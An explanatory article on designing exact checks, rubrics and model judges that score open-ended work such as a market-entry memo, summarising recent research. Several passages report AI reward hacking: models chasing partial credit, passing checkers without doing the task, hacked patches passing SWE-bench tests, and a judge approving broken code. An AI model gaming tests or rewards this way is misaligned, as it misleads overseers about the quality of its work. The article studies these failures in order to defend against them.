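Suppose a company wants a memo of at most 1,500 words that recommends entering either Brazil or Mexico. The memo must give a source for every market figure, include a five-year budget, discuss at least three risks and convince the finance director. A program cannot determine whether such a memo is good, but it can determine whether the memo meets some of these requirements. Building the tests takes four steps: split the request into separate requirements, mark the ones a program can check, write a test for each, and try the tests on good and bad examples.

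### From a request to a set of tests

A single phrase often contains several requirements. "A source for every market figure" means that each figure has a citation, the cited document exists, and the document supports the figure. A program can check the first two, but checking the third usually takes a reader.

| Requirement | What a program can test | What still needs a judge |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1,500 words | The word count | Whether the memo omits anything important |
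| A source for every market figure | Each figure has a citation, and the cited document exists | Whether the document supports the figure |
| A five-year budget | There are five yearly columns, and the lines add up | Whether the amounts are realistic |
| At least three risks | The risks section has three or more entries | Whether these are the risks that matter |
| A choice between Brazil and Mexico | The recommendation line names exactly one of them | Whether the argument supports the choice |
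| Convincing to the finance director | Nothing | Everything |

Most of what the company cares about is in the right-hand column. The tests are still a useful filter because they catch mechanical faults before anyone spends an hour reading.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) automates the sorting for model training. Its software extracts the explicit hard constraints from a request, such as length limits, counts, required or forbidden strings and formatting rules. It writes them in a restricted, structured form and compiles that form into code. A model uses a rubric to score the requirements that depend on meaning. The software extracts the constraints from the request alone, not from the model-written rubric, so mistakes in the rubric do not carry over into the code and every later attempt can reuse the same tests.

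Tests, like other programs, have bugs. *UI-Mate* (2026), which trains models to operate ordinary software through its screens, requires at minimum that a test return 0 on the starting state and 1 on a reference state in which the task is complete. This rules out tests that always pass or always fail. A test could still meet this standard while rejecting good solutions that differ from the reference, so *UI-Mate* adds a separate stage that checks whether each test correctly reflects the instruction and repairs those that do not.

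For documents, the easiest way to get bad examples is to damage good ones. A developer can take a memo that experienced reviewers approve, change a word in a quotation, delete a source or alter a budget line, and confirm that the matching test fails. The developer can then make changes that should not matter, such as writing 1500 for 1,500 or replacing straight quotation marks with curly ones, and confirm that every test still passes. Software engineers also plant faults to find out whether a test suite would catch a bug, a method called mutation testing. Planted faults tend to be simpler than real ones, so the trial should also include some memos that were bad to begin with.

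Someone also has to decide how to combine the tests' verdicts. Requiring a memo to pass every test compounds the tests' errors. If each of 20 tests wrongly rejects 2% of good memos, and the errors are independent, about a third of good memos will fail at least one test (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). Averaging avoids this, because one wrong verdict in 20 changes the score by only five percentage points, but it also gives credit for incomplete work. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which trains models on checklists that a learned verifier marks item by item, describes this trade-off. Its checklist rewards raised scores on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that rules can check, by up to 11.1 points.

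In another experiment, partial credit hurt performance. *Agnostics* (2025) trained a model to write programs in the language Lua, with a reward of 1 for passing all the tests and 0.2 for a program that ran without an error but gave wrong output. The model optimized for the 0.2 reward and ended up solving fewer Lua problems than a counterpart trained on Fortran. A sensible compromise is to make the essential requirements compulsory and average only the rest.

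### Exact checks for almost any document

To check quotations, a program finds each passage in quotation marks, retrieves the source named beside it and searches that source for the same words. Before searching, it should convert both texts to a common form so that line breaks and different styles of quotation mark don't cause false alarms. It also needs rules for ellipses and square brackets, which mark legitimate changes. An exact match shows that the source contains the words, but the quotation can still mislead, for instance if the claim is withdrawn in the source's next sentence.

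To check a citation, the program follows the link or identifier, then compares the title, authors and year in the memo with those in the record it finds. The comparison is necessary because a working link can lead to the wrong document, and language models sometimes invent a plausible title for a real author. The program should report "not found" separately from "does not match", because a failed lookup is weaker evidence of a bad citation than a mismatch. A website may be down, or a report may exist only on paper.

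A program can recompute any figure that the document gives enough information to compute. It can check that budget lines add up to their totals, that growth from 40 million to 50 million is given as 25%, not 20%, and that figures in the summary match those in the body. These checks need some tolerance for rounding, since three shares of 33.3% add up to 99.9%. It is best to base the tolerance on the number of decimal places shown, because a 1% margin on a $50 million budget could hide a $500,000 error.

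Limits on length and content need precise definitions, such as whether "five-year" counts as one word or two and whether footnotes count. A program can easily enforce a ban on the phrase "guaranteed return", but a ban on promising one is harder to enforce because a writer can make the same promise in other words. Where the definition is clear, a program is a better choice than a model judge because language models often miscount.

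In *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, the computer scientist John Regehr (2026) recommends checks that give specific output, ideally with a short counterexample. "The 2028 column adds up to 4.1 million, not 4.4 million" is much more useful than "budget inconsistent", both to a person and to a model revising its own draft.

### Testing without an answer key

Arithmetic gives the right answer for a budget total, but for many other outputs nobody knows the right answer. In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output is correct, and the difficulty of finding one is called the test-oracle problem. For example, a programmer can give a route planner a million pairs of addresses but doesn't know the best route for each pair.

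Ordinary test cases avoid this problem by using only inputs with known answers, which leaves everything else untested. Regehr describes a C compiler that the AI model Claude wrote. It passed a large standard test suite but still had 34 serious bugs that made it translate programs wrongly. Regehr argues that the tools Csmith and YARPGen would have prevented them. They generate random programs, and testers run each program through several compilers. If the translations of the same program behave differently, at least one compiler is wrong, so testers can find bugs without knowing the correct result beforehand.

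Testers can also check properties, which must hold for every input even if nobody knows the exact output. A sorted list must contain the same items as the original list. The shortest route from A to B cannot be longer than the shortest route from A to B through C. In the spreadsheet behind a market-entry memo, profit must fall if costs rise and nothing else changes, and converting every amount from dollars to euros at a fixed rate must not change which country ranks first. A program can test such properties on thousands of random assumptions and catch a formula with the wrong sign, but it cannot check whether the assumptions are plausible.

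A single property is often easy to satisfy in a useless way. One of Regehr's examples is the analysis a compiler uses to work out what values a variable might have. It has to be both sound (never wrong) and precise (informative), but an analysis that rules out no values is sound, and precision is easy if errors are allowed. When Regehr gave OpenAI's Codex tools for testing both properties, it produced better analyses than any Regehr had seen in a real compiler. Opposing checks also help with documents. A word limit alone favours memos that leave things out, while a list of required topics alone favours bloated ones. Using both makes the checks harder to satisfy badly, although a short memo can still mention every topic without analysing any of them.

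### Compiling a rubric into programs

A rubric for the memo might also require clear reasoning, relevant evidence and a measured tone. A language model can write a program that attempts to score each of these. Running the program on a draft then takes almost no compute.

*Compiling the Subjective* (Chauhan, 2026), a secondary account of the research, describes a training method built on this idea, called judge code-guided reinforcement learning. A coding model turns the rubric for each writing task into a Python scoring function. During training, this function runs in an isolated environment and supplies the reward in place of a model judge. Chauhan reports that the method scored 70.05 on creative-writing benchmarks, while training with a model judge scored 72.72 and took more than twice as long. Without a margin of error, it is hard to tell whether the 2.67-point difference is a real loss.

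According to Chauhan, the reward can even come from one of nine criteria, drawn at random for each attempt. If a draft's scores are s₁ to s₉ and each criterion is equally likely to be drawn, the expected reward is (s₁ + … + s₉)/9, the average of all nine. The individual rewards are noisier, but random noise mostly slows learning, and in the reported experiment both versions levelled off at the same performance. Chauhan objects that real criteria overlap, as factual accuracy and source attribution do. This overlap means that the full rubric counts the same quality twice, but it doesn't bias the random draw, because the expected reward is the average whether or not the scores are related.

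Chauhan also calls the execution of such code "non-hackable", which is too strong. Flattery may not affect the score a fixed program gives, but a model can still learn which words and headings earn points. Chauhan's own list of open problems includes models that satisfy each criterion separately and still write poor responses.

In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) measured how often programs of this kind pick the better of two answers. They wrote ten rubrics and had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 80 scoring programs. Each program scores the two answers separately and abstains if the scores are too close. For each of five datasets, they used up to 500 labelled pairs to set the thresholds, discard programs that did worse than chance and keep the most accurate ones. This left 8 to 21 of the 80 programs. A statistical model then combined their votes, giving more weight to programs it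 estimated to be more accurate. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which the verdict matched the label; guessing would give 50%.

| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Programs | GPT-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | 81.13 | 97.34 |
| PandaLM | Human annotators | 70.38 | 79.93 |
| MultiPref | Majority of four human annotators | 72.23 | 75.63 |
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | 88.78 | 97.52 |
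| Preference-700K | Humans and language models | 67.82 | 73.67 |
| All pairs together | | 78.11 | 87.68 |

The programs were as accurate overall as a model judge with 13 billion parameters, and 47 times as fast. They did best on the two datasets that GPT-4 labelled. Those pairs may simply be easier, since the model judges also did best on them. Another possible explanation is that a model's preferences depend more on surface features that programs can count. On MultiPref, which people labelled, the programs came within 3.4 points of GPT-4.1. Huang and colleagues had removed ties and pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, so every judge would probably be less accurate on unfiltered pairs.

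Programs can also be combined with a model judge. When Huang and colleagues sent the least certain pairs to a small language model, accuracy usually peaked when the model judged about a third to two-fifths of the pairs, and could exceed the model's accuracy alone. In another experiment, they used the programs' verdicts on 20,000 pairs to train a reward model. Writing the programs cost about $7, compared with $364 for GPT-4's labels on the same pairs. That model scored 55.8% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, against 52.2% for one trained on GPT-4's labels. With a second dataset, the scores were 61.6% and 57.5%. None of these reward models scored far above guessing.

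### Which criteria survive translation into code

The ten rubrics replace some criteria with text features that a program can measure. They measure relevance by the overlap between the words of the question and those of the answer, and readability by sentence length and syllable counts. For factual accuracy, they use "factual accuracy indicators", such as citations, names, dates and numbers. A program that sees only the answer can count the dates in it but cannot determine whether they are right.

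Huang and colleagues tested how easily such features mislead the programs. They took pairs of equally good answers, altered one answer without improving it, and recorded how often the verdict changed. Adding fake or irrelevant citations changed the verdict in 20.3% of cases. Adding headings, bullet points and emojis changed it in 23.1%, more than for any of the nine model judges tested. Padding an answer with filler changed it in only 9.3%. The order of the answers never mattered, because each program scores them separately.

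Since anyone can read the code, the researchers asked a coding agent to find and remove these biases. Among other things, it deleted the bonuses for numbered lists and bullet points. After these edits, decorative formatting changed 13.7% of verdicts, although the decorated answer won slightly more often than before (53.3%, up from 48.9%). Fake citations still changed 17.3% of verdicts. That bias is harder to edit out, because a program that never looks up citations has little basis for telling real ones from fakes. The citation check described earlier would catch many of the fakes.

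A criterion can be turned into code if a program can check it against the text itself or a source it can consult. Arithmetic, length, required sections and the wording of quotations all qualify. "Well supported by evidence" qualifies only in part, because a program can confirm that the sources exist but a reader has to judge whether they support the argument. Criteria about the effect on a reader are the hardest to turn into code. According to Chauhan, the judge-code research did not examine whether criteria such as empathy can be coded at all. A program that scores a charity's letter to a bereaved donor might count phrases such as "sorry for your loss". These phrases may well accompany kindness in letters that people write with care, but a template containing all of them would get full marks even if it named the wrong person as the deceased.

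Software has similar gaps. Regehr knows of no good executable test for a program's architecture, and thinks an interface's polish needs human oversight. In one project Regehr describes, a coding agent built a web-page parser against a large test suite but structured it so poorly that the human author had to guide the agent in reorganising it.

A reference text can make criteria about content easier to code, because the program has something to compare a draft with. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) derives rule-checkable rewards from reference answers to open-ended tasks. Two small models trained on these rewards scored 2.3 and 2.7 points higher than when trained with a learned reward model. But the method needs a good reference for each task, and a company still deciding between Brazil and Mexico has no reference memo with the right decision.

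### Rebuilding a task so that the answer is known

Another approach is to change the task so that it has a right answer. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions, which a program can mark. Chauhan describes Golden Goose, a method that removes an important reasoning step from a text and mixes it with plausible wrong alternatives. The method produced 700,000 tasks from ordinary internet text. The marking is exact, but it tests whether a model can recognise a good passage, which is a different skill from writing one.

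*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards (RLSVR). The training environment sets a hidden condition, the model still does the original writing task but under that condition, and someone then has to infer the condition from the results. The environment has a record of the condition, so it can mark the inference exactly.

The main example, SpyRL, is a game with five players, all controlled by the model in training. Each player has to summarise a government report. Four of them get the full report, and the fifth, the spy, gets a version with 20% of the text masked. After all five have written their summaries, each player reads the whole set and votes on which one the spy wrote. A correct vote earns a reward.

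The writers' rewards depend on how many votes they attract:

spy: −β(m_s − m̄)

informed writer j: (β/4)(m_s − m̄) − λ(m_j − m̄)

Here m_s is the number of votes against the spy, m_j is the number against writer j, and m̄ is the average number against the four informed writers. The constants β and λ set the strength of the two terms. Suppose the spy gets three votes, one informed writer gets two and the others get none. Then m̄ is 0.5, the spy's reward is −2.5β, and each informed writer gains 0.625β. The informed writer with two votes also loses 1.5λ, while the other three each gain a further 0.5λ. The five rewards add up to zero, and every writer gets a higher reward by not looking like someone who missed part of the report.

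Only the voters' reward comes from an exact check. The writers' reward depends on other players' opinions, and the paper's pseudocode labels it non-verifiable. If voters wrongly associated short sentences with the spy, writers would learn to avoid them. Training the voters limits this problem, because they lose reward when they rely on misleading signs. In a mathematical version of the game, a model that scored 68.2% on a standard test before training reached 79.5% when writers and voters trained in turn, but only 72.3% when the voters stayed fixed.

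The results for writing are encouraging. Ten doctoral students ranked anonymous stories from four versions of the same small model. They ranked SpyRL's story above the untrained model's for 80% of the prompts in one set and 85% in another. Only one student evaluated each prompt, so we don't know how much the students would have agreed. When GPT-4o judged the stories, SpyRL won 48% to 49% of comparisons against a model trained on GPT-4o's rubric scores, while avoiding about $900 in judging costs. That comparison probably favoured the rubric-trained model, since GPT-4o had also supplied its training rewards.

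The choice of game affects whether training improves other skills. A model trained on the mathematical version became worse at creative writing, winning 40.9% of comparisons with its untrained counterpart, while one trained on summaries won 59.1%. For the market-entry memo, a team could withhold the market data from one of five writers and see whether readers can identify that writer's memo. If they can't, the other four probably made little use of the data. Even if they can, the test shows only that the data affected the memos, not that anyone recommended the right country.

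### How exact verdicts miss the goal

Mathematics checkers can reject correct answers over notation, and how often they do so depends heavily on their settings. In an audit in Gupta and Joshi's survey, four configurations of widely used checkers marked the same rewritten answers, each mathematically identical to the reference, and accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, rule-based checkers accepted on average 86% to 93% of correct mathematical answers, but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions, which people can phrase in many more ways. A memo checker that looks for "33%" will similarly miss "a third of the market".

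Software tests more often accept wrong work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects that uses tests to decide whether a proposed patch fixes the bug. An automated attacker that searched for wrong patches found one that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. This figure measures how often a deliberate search succeeds, not the share of ordinary patches that are wrong. Thin test suites also inflate ordinary scores. When researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by a factor of 80, the largest drop in models' measured success rates ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on the number of attempts allowed.

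More tests help only if the new tests are correct. Language models wrote additional tests to repair the weak suites, but 61.9% of these wrongly rejected the reference patch, which was known to be correct. Running each new test on the reference patch exposes this defect immediately, but it doesn't expose tests that accept the reference patch and reject other valid solutions. On another set of programming problems, an expanded suite rejected some model-written programs, 15.3% of which the original tests had accepted. Inspection suggested that only about half of those accepted programs were wrong.

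A check can also run without error and still test the wrong thing. In one logic benchmark in the survey, models had to find a general rule that explained a set of examples, but the checker tested only whether their answers labelled the examples correctly. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one trained model listed the labels without finding a rule.

Even formal proofs have this weakness. Lean is a programming language for mathematics, and its kernel, a small core program, checks that a proof proves its formal statement. The kernel cannot check that the statement expresses the intended problem. For example, a theorem about all even prime numbers greater than ten is trivially true, because there are no such numbers. An audit of five benchmarks reported 4,833 findings, including empty statements of this kind and statements that nobody could prove, and confirmed 398 of the findings mechanically.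 A spreadsheet has the same problem if it correctly calculates that Brazil offers higher revenue when the company asked about profit.

The Qwen Team's coding work shows that examining the tests and the agents' behaviour can greatly improve a check. Its training tasks come from real bug fixes on GitHub, and each task's tests must fail on the original faulty code and pass on the corrected code. Such tests may still check for something the instructions never mention, so the team built an AI agent to judge whether each task's instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. Measured against human annotations, the agent's F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases, was about 91 out of 100 for clarity and 81 for the match between tests and instructions. Faulty tasks were much more common among those the model never solved. If every draft fails a test, the author should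 therefore inspect the test before concluding that the task is hard.

The Qwen Team also monitored how its agents reached their solutions, because the tests examined only the finished code. With both the quality filter and the monitoring, the rate of hacked solutions that passed fell from 28.57% to 0.56% across three versions of SWE-bench, and the rate of clean solutions rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. These figures do not separate the effects of the two measures. If both rates are shares of the same attempts, the total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so anyone looking only at the test results would have concluded that the model had become worse.

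## Building a model judge with a rubric

A model judge can attempt questions about the market-entry memo that exact checks can't answer, such as whether the evidence supports the recommended country. The simplest judge is a language model prompted with the task, the memo and a request for a grade. The designer has to decide whether the judge scores memos one at a time or compares them, whether it gives one grade or several, who writes the criteria, how much each criterion counts, what evidence the judge can inspect, and how many judges to use.

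### Scores or comparisons

Picking the better of two memos is often easier than scoring either, but a hundred drafts make 4,950 pairs. Many judges also favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so careful teams run each pair in both orders. Scoring each memo separately avoids both problems, and the scores can serve directly as rewards in training. However, a judge with a five-point scale gives many different memos a 4, which leaves them tied.

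Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, get finer scores out of an ordinary language model. Before it writes a grade, the model assigns a probability to every possible grade, and an ordinary judge reports only the most probable one. Kwok and colleagues take the average instead. If a judge gives one memo a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, its score is 4.4. A memo with a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5 scores 4.1. They also repeat each reading and average over several criteria, so the full score is

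R = (1/CK) · Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g) · φ(v_g)

where C is the number of criteria, K the number of readings, p(v_g) the probability of grade g in a given reading, and φ(v_g) that grade's numerical value.

They tested this on Terminal-Bench, where AI agents do computer work through a command line, by asking the judge to tell successful attempts from failed ones. The ordinary judge gave both attempts the same score in 26.7% of pairs, while the averaged score produced no ties. The gains in accuracy were modest. Moving from the coarsest scale to 20 levels raised it from 73.1% to 77.5%, and using 16 readings instead of one raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. Using three criteria together gave 78.3%, compared with about 76% for each alone.

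Breaking ties also creates errors. On one pair that Kwok and colleagues ran 100 times, the ordinary five-point judge was right 12 times, tied 88 times and was never wrong. The 20-level score was right 77 times and wrong 23 times. The 20-level score is clearly better for automatic selection, but a team that can pass tied memos to a human reader might prefer the five-point judge.

When a team does want comparisons, it does not need all 4,950 pairings of 100 drafts. Kwok and colleagues first arrange the drafts in a random ring and compare neighbours. Each draft appears once in each position, so position bias cancels out on average. They then compare every draft only with the k leaders from the ring. For N drafts, the total is N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, or 585 for 100 drafts and five leaders.

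### One grade or separate criteria

A request for one grade out of ten leaves the judge to decide what matters, and it may decide differently for each memo. A rubric settles this in advance. If criterion j has weight w_j, and the verdict c_j is 1 when the memo meets the criterion and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1, so scores from rubrics of different lengths can be compared. If a rubric has only one criterion, and that criterion can be checked exactly, the score is the pass-or-fail reward used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

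In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores can train a model in medicine and science. They collected about 20,000 questions in each field. For each question, a strong model saw a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (an error to avoid). GPT-4o-mini then judged answers from the seven-billion-parameter model being trained. In the explicit version, the judge checked each criterion and the formula above combined the verdicts. In the implicit version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one grade from 1 to 10.

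Gunjal and colleagues compared these with a direct grade from 1 to 10 without a rubric, a grade based on comparison with the reference answer, and a generic list of criteria used for every question. The main test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The implicit version scored up to 31% higher there, in relative terms, than direct grading. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7%. The generic list did worse than rubrics written for each question because it missed what particular questions required.

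GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the larger gain may reflect what that model tends to score highly. The multiple-choice result does not have this problem. Another experiment, tested on 1,000 held-out conversations, separates the value of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| Source of the training reward | HealthBench score |
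|---|---|
| Direct grade | 23.9% |
| Grade by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric alone helped about as much as a reference answer alone, and using both helped more. A judge of strategy can't use both, because nobody has a reference memo, but the result suggests that a rubric is still worth having.

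The implicit version did better overall than the explicit one, whose fixed weights Gunjal and colleagues found brittle. But one grade for the whole rubric does not show which criterion a memo failed, and both the writer revising the memo and anyone checking the judge need to know that.

### Who writes the rubric, and from what

A plausible rubric can make a judge less accurate. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write rubrics from the task alone and then use them to pick the better of two answers. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs in subjects such as mathematics and coding, its accuracy fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9% with one. When GPT-4o saw sample answers before writing the rubric, its accuracy rose to 66.8%. On a second dataset, which contains about 10,200 human preferences, GPT-4o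 was slightly less accurate with rubrics written this way (64.7%) than with no rubric (67.1%).

Shen and colleagues then refined the rubrics. If more than two of eight sample answers met a criterion, they treated it as too broad and had the model split it. "Discusses the risks", for example, might become "estimates the loss if the currency falls by a fifth". They dropped criteria that favoured a weak model's answers over a strong model's, removed near-duplicates and gave less weight to criteria whose results tend to agree. The average rubric grew from about 7 criteria to about 20, and accuracy reached 73.3% on JudgeBench and 73.7% on the human preferences.

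*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) points out that criteria drawn from sample answers can miss anything that all the samples get right or all get wrong. If no sample memo mentions import tariffs, comparing the samples will not suggest a criterion about tariffs. Liu and Wang therefore trained a small model to write rubrics from the instruction alone, after reasoning about what the user wants and how an answer could seem relevant but still fail. When they trained it further to separate preferred answers from rejected ones, its accuracy rose but its rubrics agreed less with those of experts, so a rubric can lead to the right choice for reasons an expert would not give.

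A team can combine the two methods by drafting criteria from the task, preferably with an expert, then testing them on real memos. A broad criterion that nearly every memo meets probably needs splitting. An essential requirement should stay even if every sample meets it, because later drafts may not. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), which uses expert-curated rubrics, recommends "maximum viable atomicity", or splitting criteria as far as is still useful. For example, "Gives a realistic and well-sourced budget" should be two criteria, since a judge cannot give one clear verdict on a budget that is realistic but unsourced.

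### Weights that let formatting win

Gunjal and colleagues gave their labels fixed weights: 1.0 for Essential, 0.9 for Pitfall, 0.7 for Important and 0.3 for Optional. Suppose a judge uses a rubric with these weights to score two versions of the market-entry memo. The plain memo recommends the right country and analyses the main risk, in unbroken paragraphs. The polished memo is well laid out, but it recommends one country when its evidence supports the other.

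| Criterion | Original weight | Repaired weight | Plain memo | Polished memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence supports the recommended country | 1.0 | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Analyses the risk most likely to ruin the plan | 0.7 | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Opens with a summary | 0.3 | 0.075 | Not met | Met |
| Uses headings | 0.3 | 0.075 | Not met | Met |
| Puts market figures in a table | 0.3 | 0.075 | Not met | Met |
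| Lists the risks as bullet points | 0.3 | 0.075 | Not met | Met |
| **Score with original weights** | | | **0.59** | **0.66** |
| **Score with repaired weights** | | | **0.85** | **0.50** |

With the original weights, the plain memo scores 1.7 of a possible 2.9 points and the polished one scores 1.9. Each of the four formatting criteria is worth only 0.3, but together they are worth 1.2, more than the central judgement. The corrected rubric divides a total of 0.3 points among the four. It is better to set a total for the group, because otherwise each new formatting criterion would give formatting more weight.

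The four formatting criteria also tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide little more information than one would. Shen and colleagues derive an upper limit on the judge's error rate that falls as the ratio (w·μ)²/(wᵀΣw) increases, where w is the list of weights, μ measures how strongly each criterion favours the better answer, and Σ records how large the criteria's errors are and how much they overlap. With four equally weighted criteria, the ratio is four times that of a single criterion if their errors are independent, but no higher than for one if their errors are identical. Reducing the weights of overlapping criteria made GPT-4o about one percentage point more accurate than letting a model choose the weights. Most of the improvement in that study therefore came from better criteria rather than better weights.

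Even with good weights, a memo can make up for a fatal flaw with enough minor strengths. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with a gate that scores any answer zero if it fails an essential criterion.

Liu and Wang rank hard rules ahead of softer principles, using

S = (number of hard rules met) + (sum of the principle scores) / (101 × number of principles)

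Each principle gets a score from 0 to 100, so the second term is always less than 1 and affects the ranking only among answers that meet the same number of hard rules. If the first two rows of the table are hard rules and the formatting criteria are principles, the plain memo scores 2 and the polished memo scores at most 1.99.

The choice of essential criteria matters a lot in both methods. In Liu and Wang's formula every hard rule counts equally, so a memo that runs ten words over the limit loses as much as one that recommends the wrong country. With a gate, one mistaken verdict on an essential criterion reduces a sound memo's score to zero. It makes sense to keep essential criteria few and to check the judge's verdicts on them most carefully.

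### What the judge can inspect

Language models often miscount, so Liu and Wang let their judge write and run short Python programs. The judge uses a program to count the words in an answer and cites the output, but it uses its own reasoning to assess qualities such as vivid language. It ran a program in 59% of their training examples. The resulting system, built from four-billion-parameter models, was more accurate on average than rubric-based judges twice its size that compare answers in pairs.

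Programs and models can also divide the work by criterion. In Yu and colleagues' system, a model extracts a value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The system withholds the correct value from the model, which might otherwise copy it instead of reading the answer. In tasks about pictures, it also withholds the picture, because the model could solve the task itself and give credit to an answer that never stated the solution. A model judging memos could similarly credit a memo with a forecast it never stated if the prompt contained the finance team's own forecast.

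Hiding information helps when the judge might fill in something the work leaves out, but when the work consists of files, the judge usually needs to see more. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents doing investment-banking tasks that produce spreadsheets, slides and documents. Two bankers checked each of 2,464 criteria, such as whether a figure follows from its inputs, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. Many of these criteria depend on formulas, layout or links between files, which disappear when software converts a spreadsheet to plain text.

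Dücker and colleagues therefore built Gandalf, a judge that works in the same environment as the agent. After the agent has finished, Gandalf opens the original files, runs code on them and decides what to inspect for each criterion, but it cannot change the agent's work. It also receives written guidance on the conventions of the field, such as which accounting entries should be negative. The researchers measured performance by F1 score on unmet criteria rather than accuracy, because a judge that always answered "met" would be 66.3% accurate. With a cheap model, Gandalf scored 0.864 at a fifth of the cost of the best existing judge, which scored 0.852.

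A judge that has inspected the files can also report what it found. In *Reward Engine*, Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026) require every verdict to come with a receipt, such as "expected 78%, observed 92%: fail". The receipt shows whether the judge found a real fault or could not open the file. Before using a rubric, they test it on good examples, examples with a planted error and near misses. They accept a repair to the rubric only if it fixes a failure and breaks no cases that the rubric already judged correctly. They then freeze the rubric so that the standard stays the same while an agent revises its work. On two sets of office and agent tasks, the finished rubrics did not reverse the benchmark's ranking for 82.3% and 80.5% of pairs. However, language models labelled the test cases, so this process can preserve wrong labels.

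### Biases, several judges and small judges

Cameron Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists several known biases of model judges. They may favour an answer because of its position or length, or because the same model wrote it, and they struggle with questions they cannot solve themselves. A team can measure the first two biases by swapping the order of two memos or adding a page of filler to one, then counting how often the verdict changes. Using judge and writer models from different companies may reduce a judge's bias towards its own output, though such models can still favour the same style.

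Length bias has large effects when a model trains on a judge's verdicts. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with the same medical rubrics but different judges. With one judge, the share of answers that reached a 4,000-character limit rose from 4% to 97%. With another, adding a length penalty halved the average length of the answers and slightly improved their average score.

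Liu and colleagues also found that the choice of judge made a substantial difference. Their model scored 0.257 on HealthBench before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 afterwards, depending on the judge. Training with the average of two judges, which had led to scores of 0.296 and 0.338 separately, produced a score of 0.307, less than the better judge achieved alone. Ignoring the roughly 5% of answers on which the two disagreed most raised the score to 0.347. The best method, which used another pair of judges and also gave more weight to the more confident one, reached 0.364.

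Disagreement between judges is a useful warning, and a team with human reviewers can have them read the memos its judges disagree on. Agreement is weaker evidence, because judges often make the same mistakes, as the nine leading judges in Gupta and Joshi's survey did.

Small judges can save most of the judging time. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that a model with 1.7 billion parameters was poor at writing verdicts on science answers, with an F1 score of 0.443. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the verdict from the model's internal activity, and the F1 score rose to 0.835. Using the probe as the judge in training raised another model's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. With an eight-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts, the rubric score reached 0.594 and judging took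 10.7 times as long.

The probe had learned from GPT-4o's verdicts on the same kind of task, while the larger judge had no such training, so this comparison does not show that small judges are better in general. When Xie and colleagues put a probe on the eight-billion-parameter model, it scored slightly higher still (0.864). A probe also learns GPT-4o's errors, so using one makes judging cheaper but not more accurate than GPT-4o.

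### A high score for broken programs

A model judge's overall score can stay high even when most of the code it grades is invalid. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) repeated an earlier evaluation of a model that had trained on a judge's verdicts, using 421 short programming problems. The share of answers that were not valid Python rose from 0.42% in the first run to 66.9% in the second, mostly because of misplaced closing brackets. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter model that read the code without running it, gave scores of 96.67% in the first run and 93.95% in the second.

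Part of the explanation is that the evaluation gave the model 32 attempts at each problem and counted a success if the judge approved any of them. If a judge wrongly approved only 10% of broken programs, independently each time, it would still approve at least one of 32 broken programs for about 97% of problems (1 − 0.9³² ≈ 0.97). On single attempts, the judge did score the damaged model 16 percentage points below the undamaged model it was trained from. With 128 attempts, the gap shrank to 0.7 points.

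The judge also approved 60.6% of the damaged model's invalid programs, none of which could run. With 128 attempts per problem, it approved at least one answer for 96.4% of the problems, while tests that ran the code found a working answer for 28.3%. That gap is somewhat inflated because many problems did not state the function name that the tests expected.

The study covers one incident with an older judge, and Fetanat could not determine what caused the damage. It does not show that the model learned to exploit the judge, but it is strong evidence that a judge's score can stay stable while the work gets worse. A syntax check, which takes very little compute, exposed the problem at once. For memos, a team can likewise report the results of exact checks beside the judge's score, and the average draft's score beside the best draft's.

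### When judges prefer machine writing

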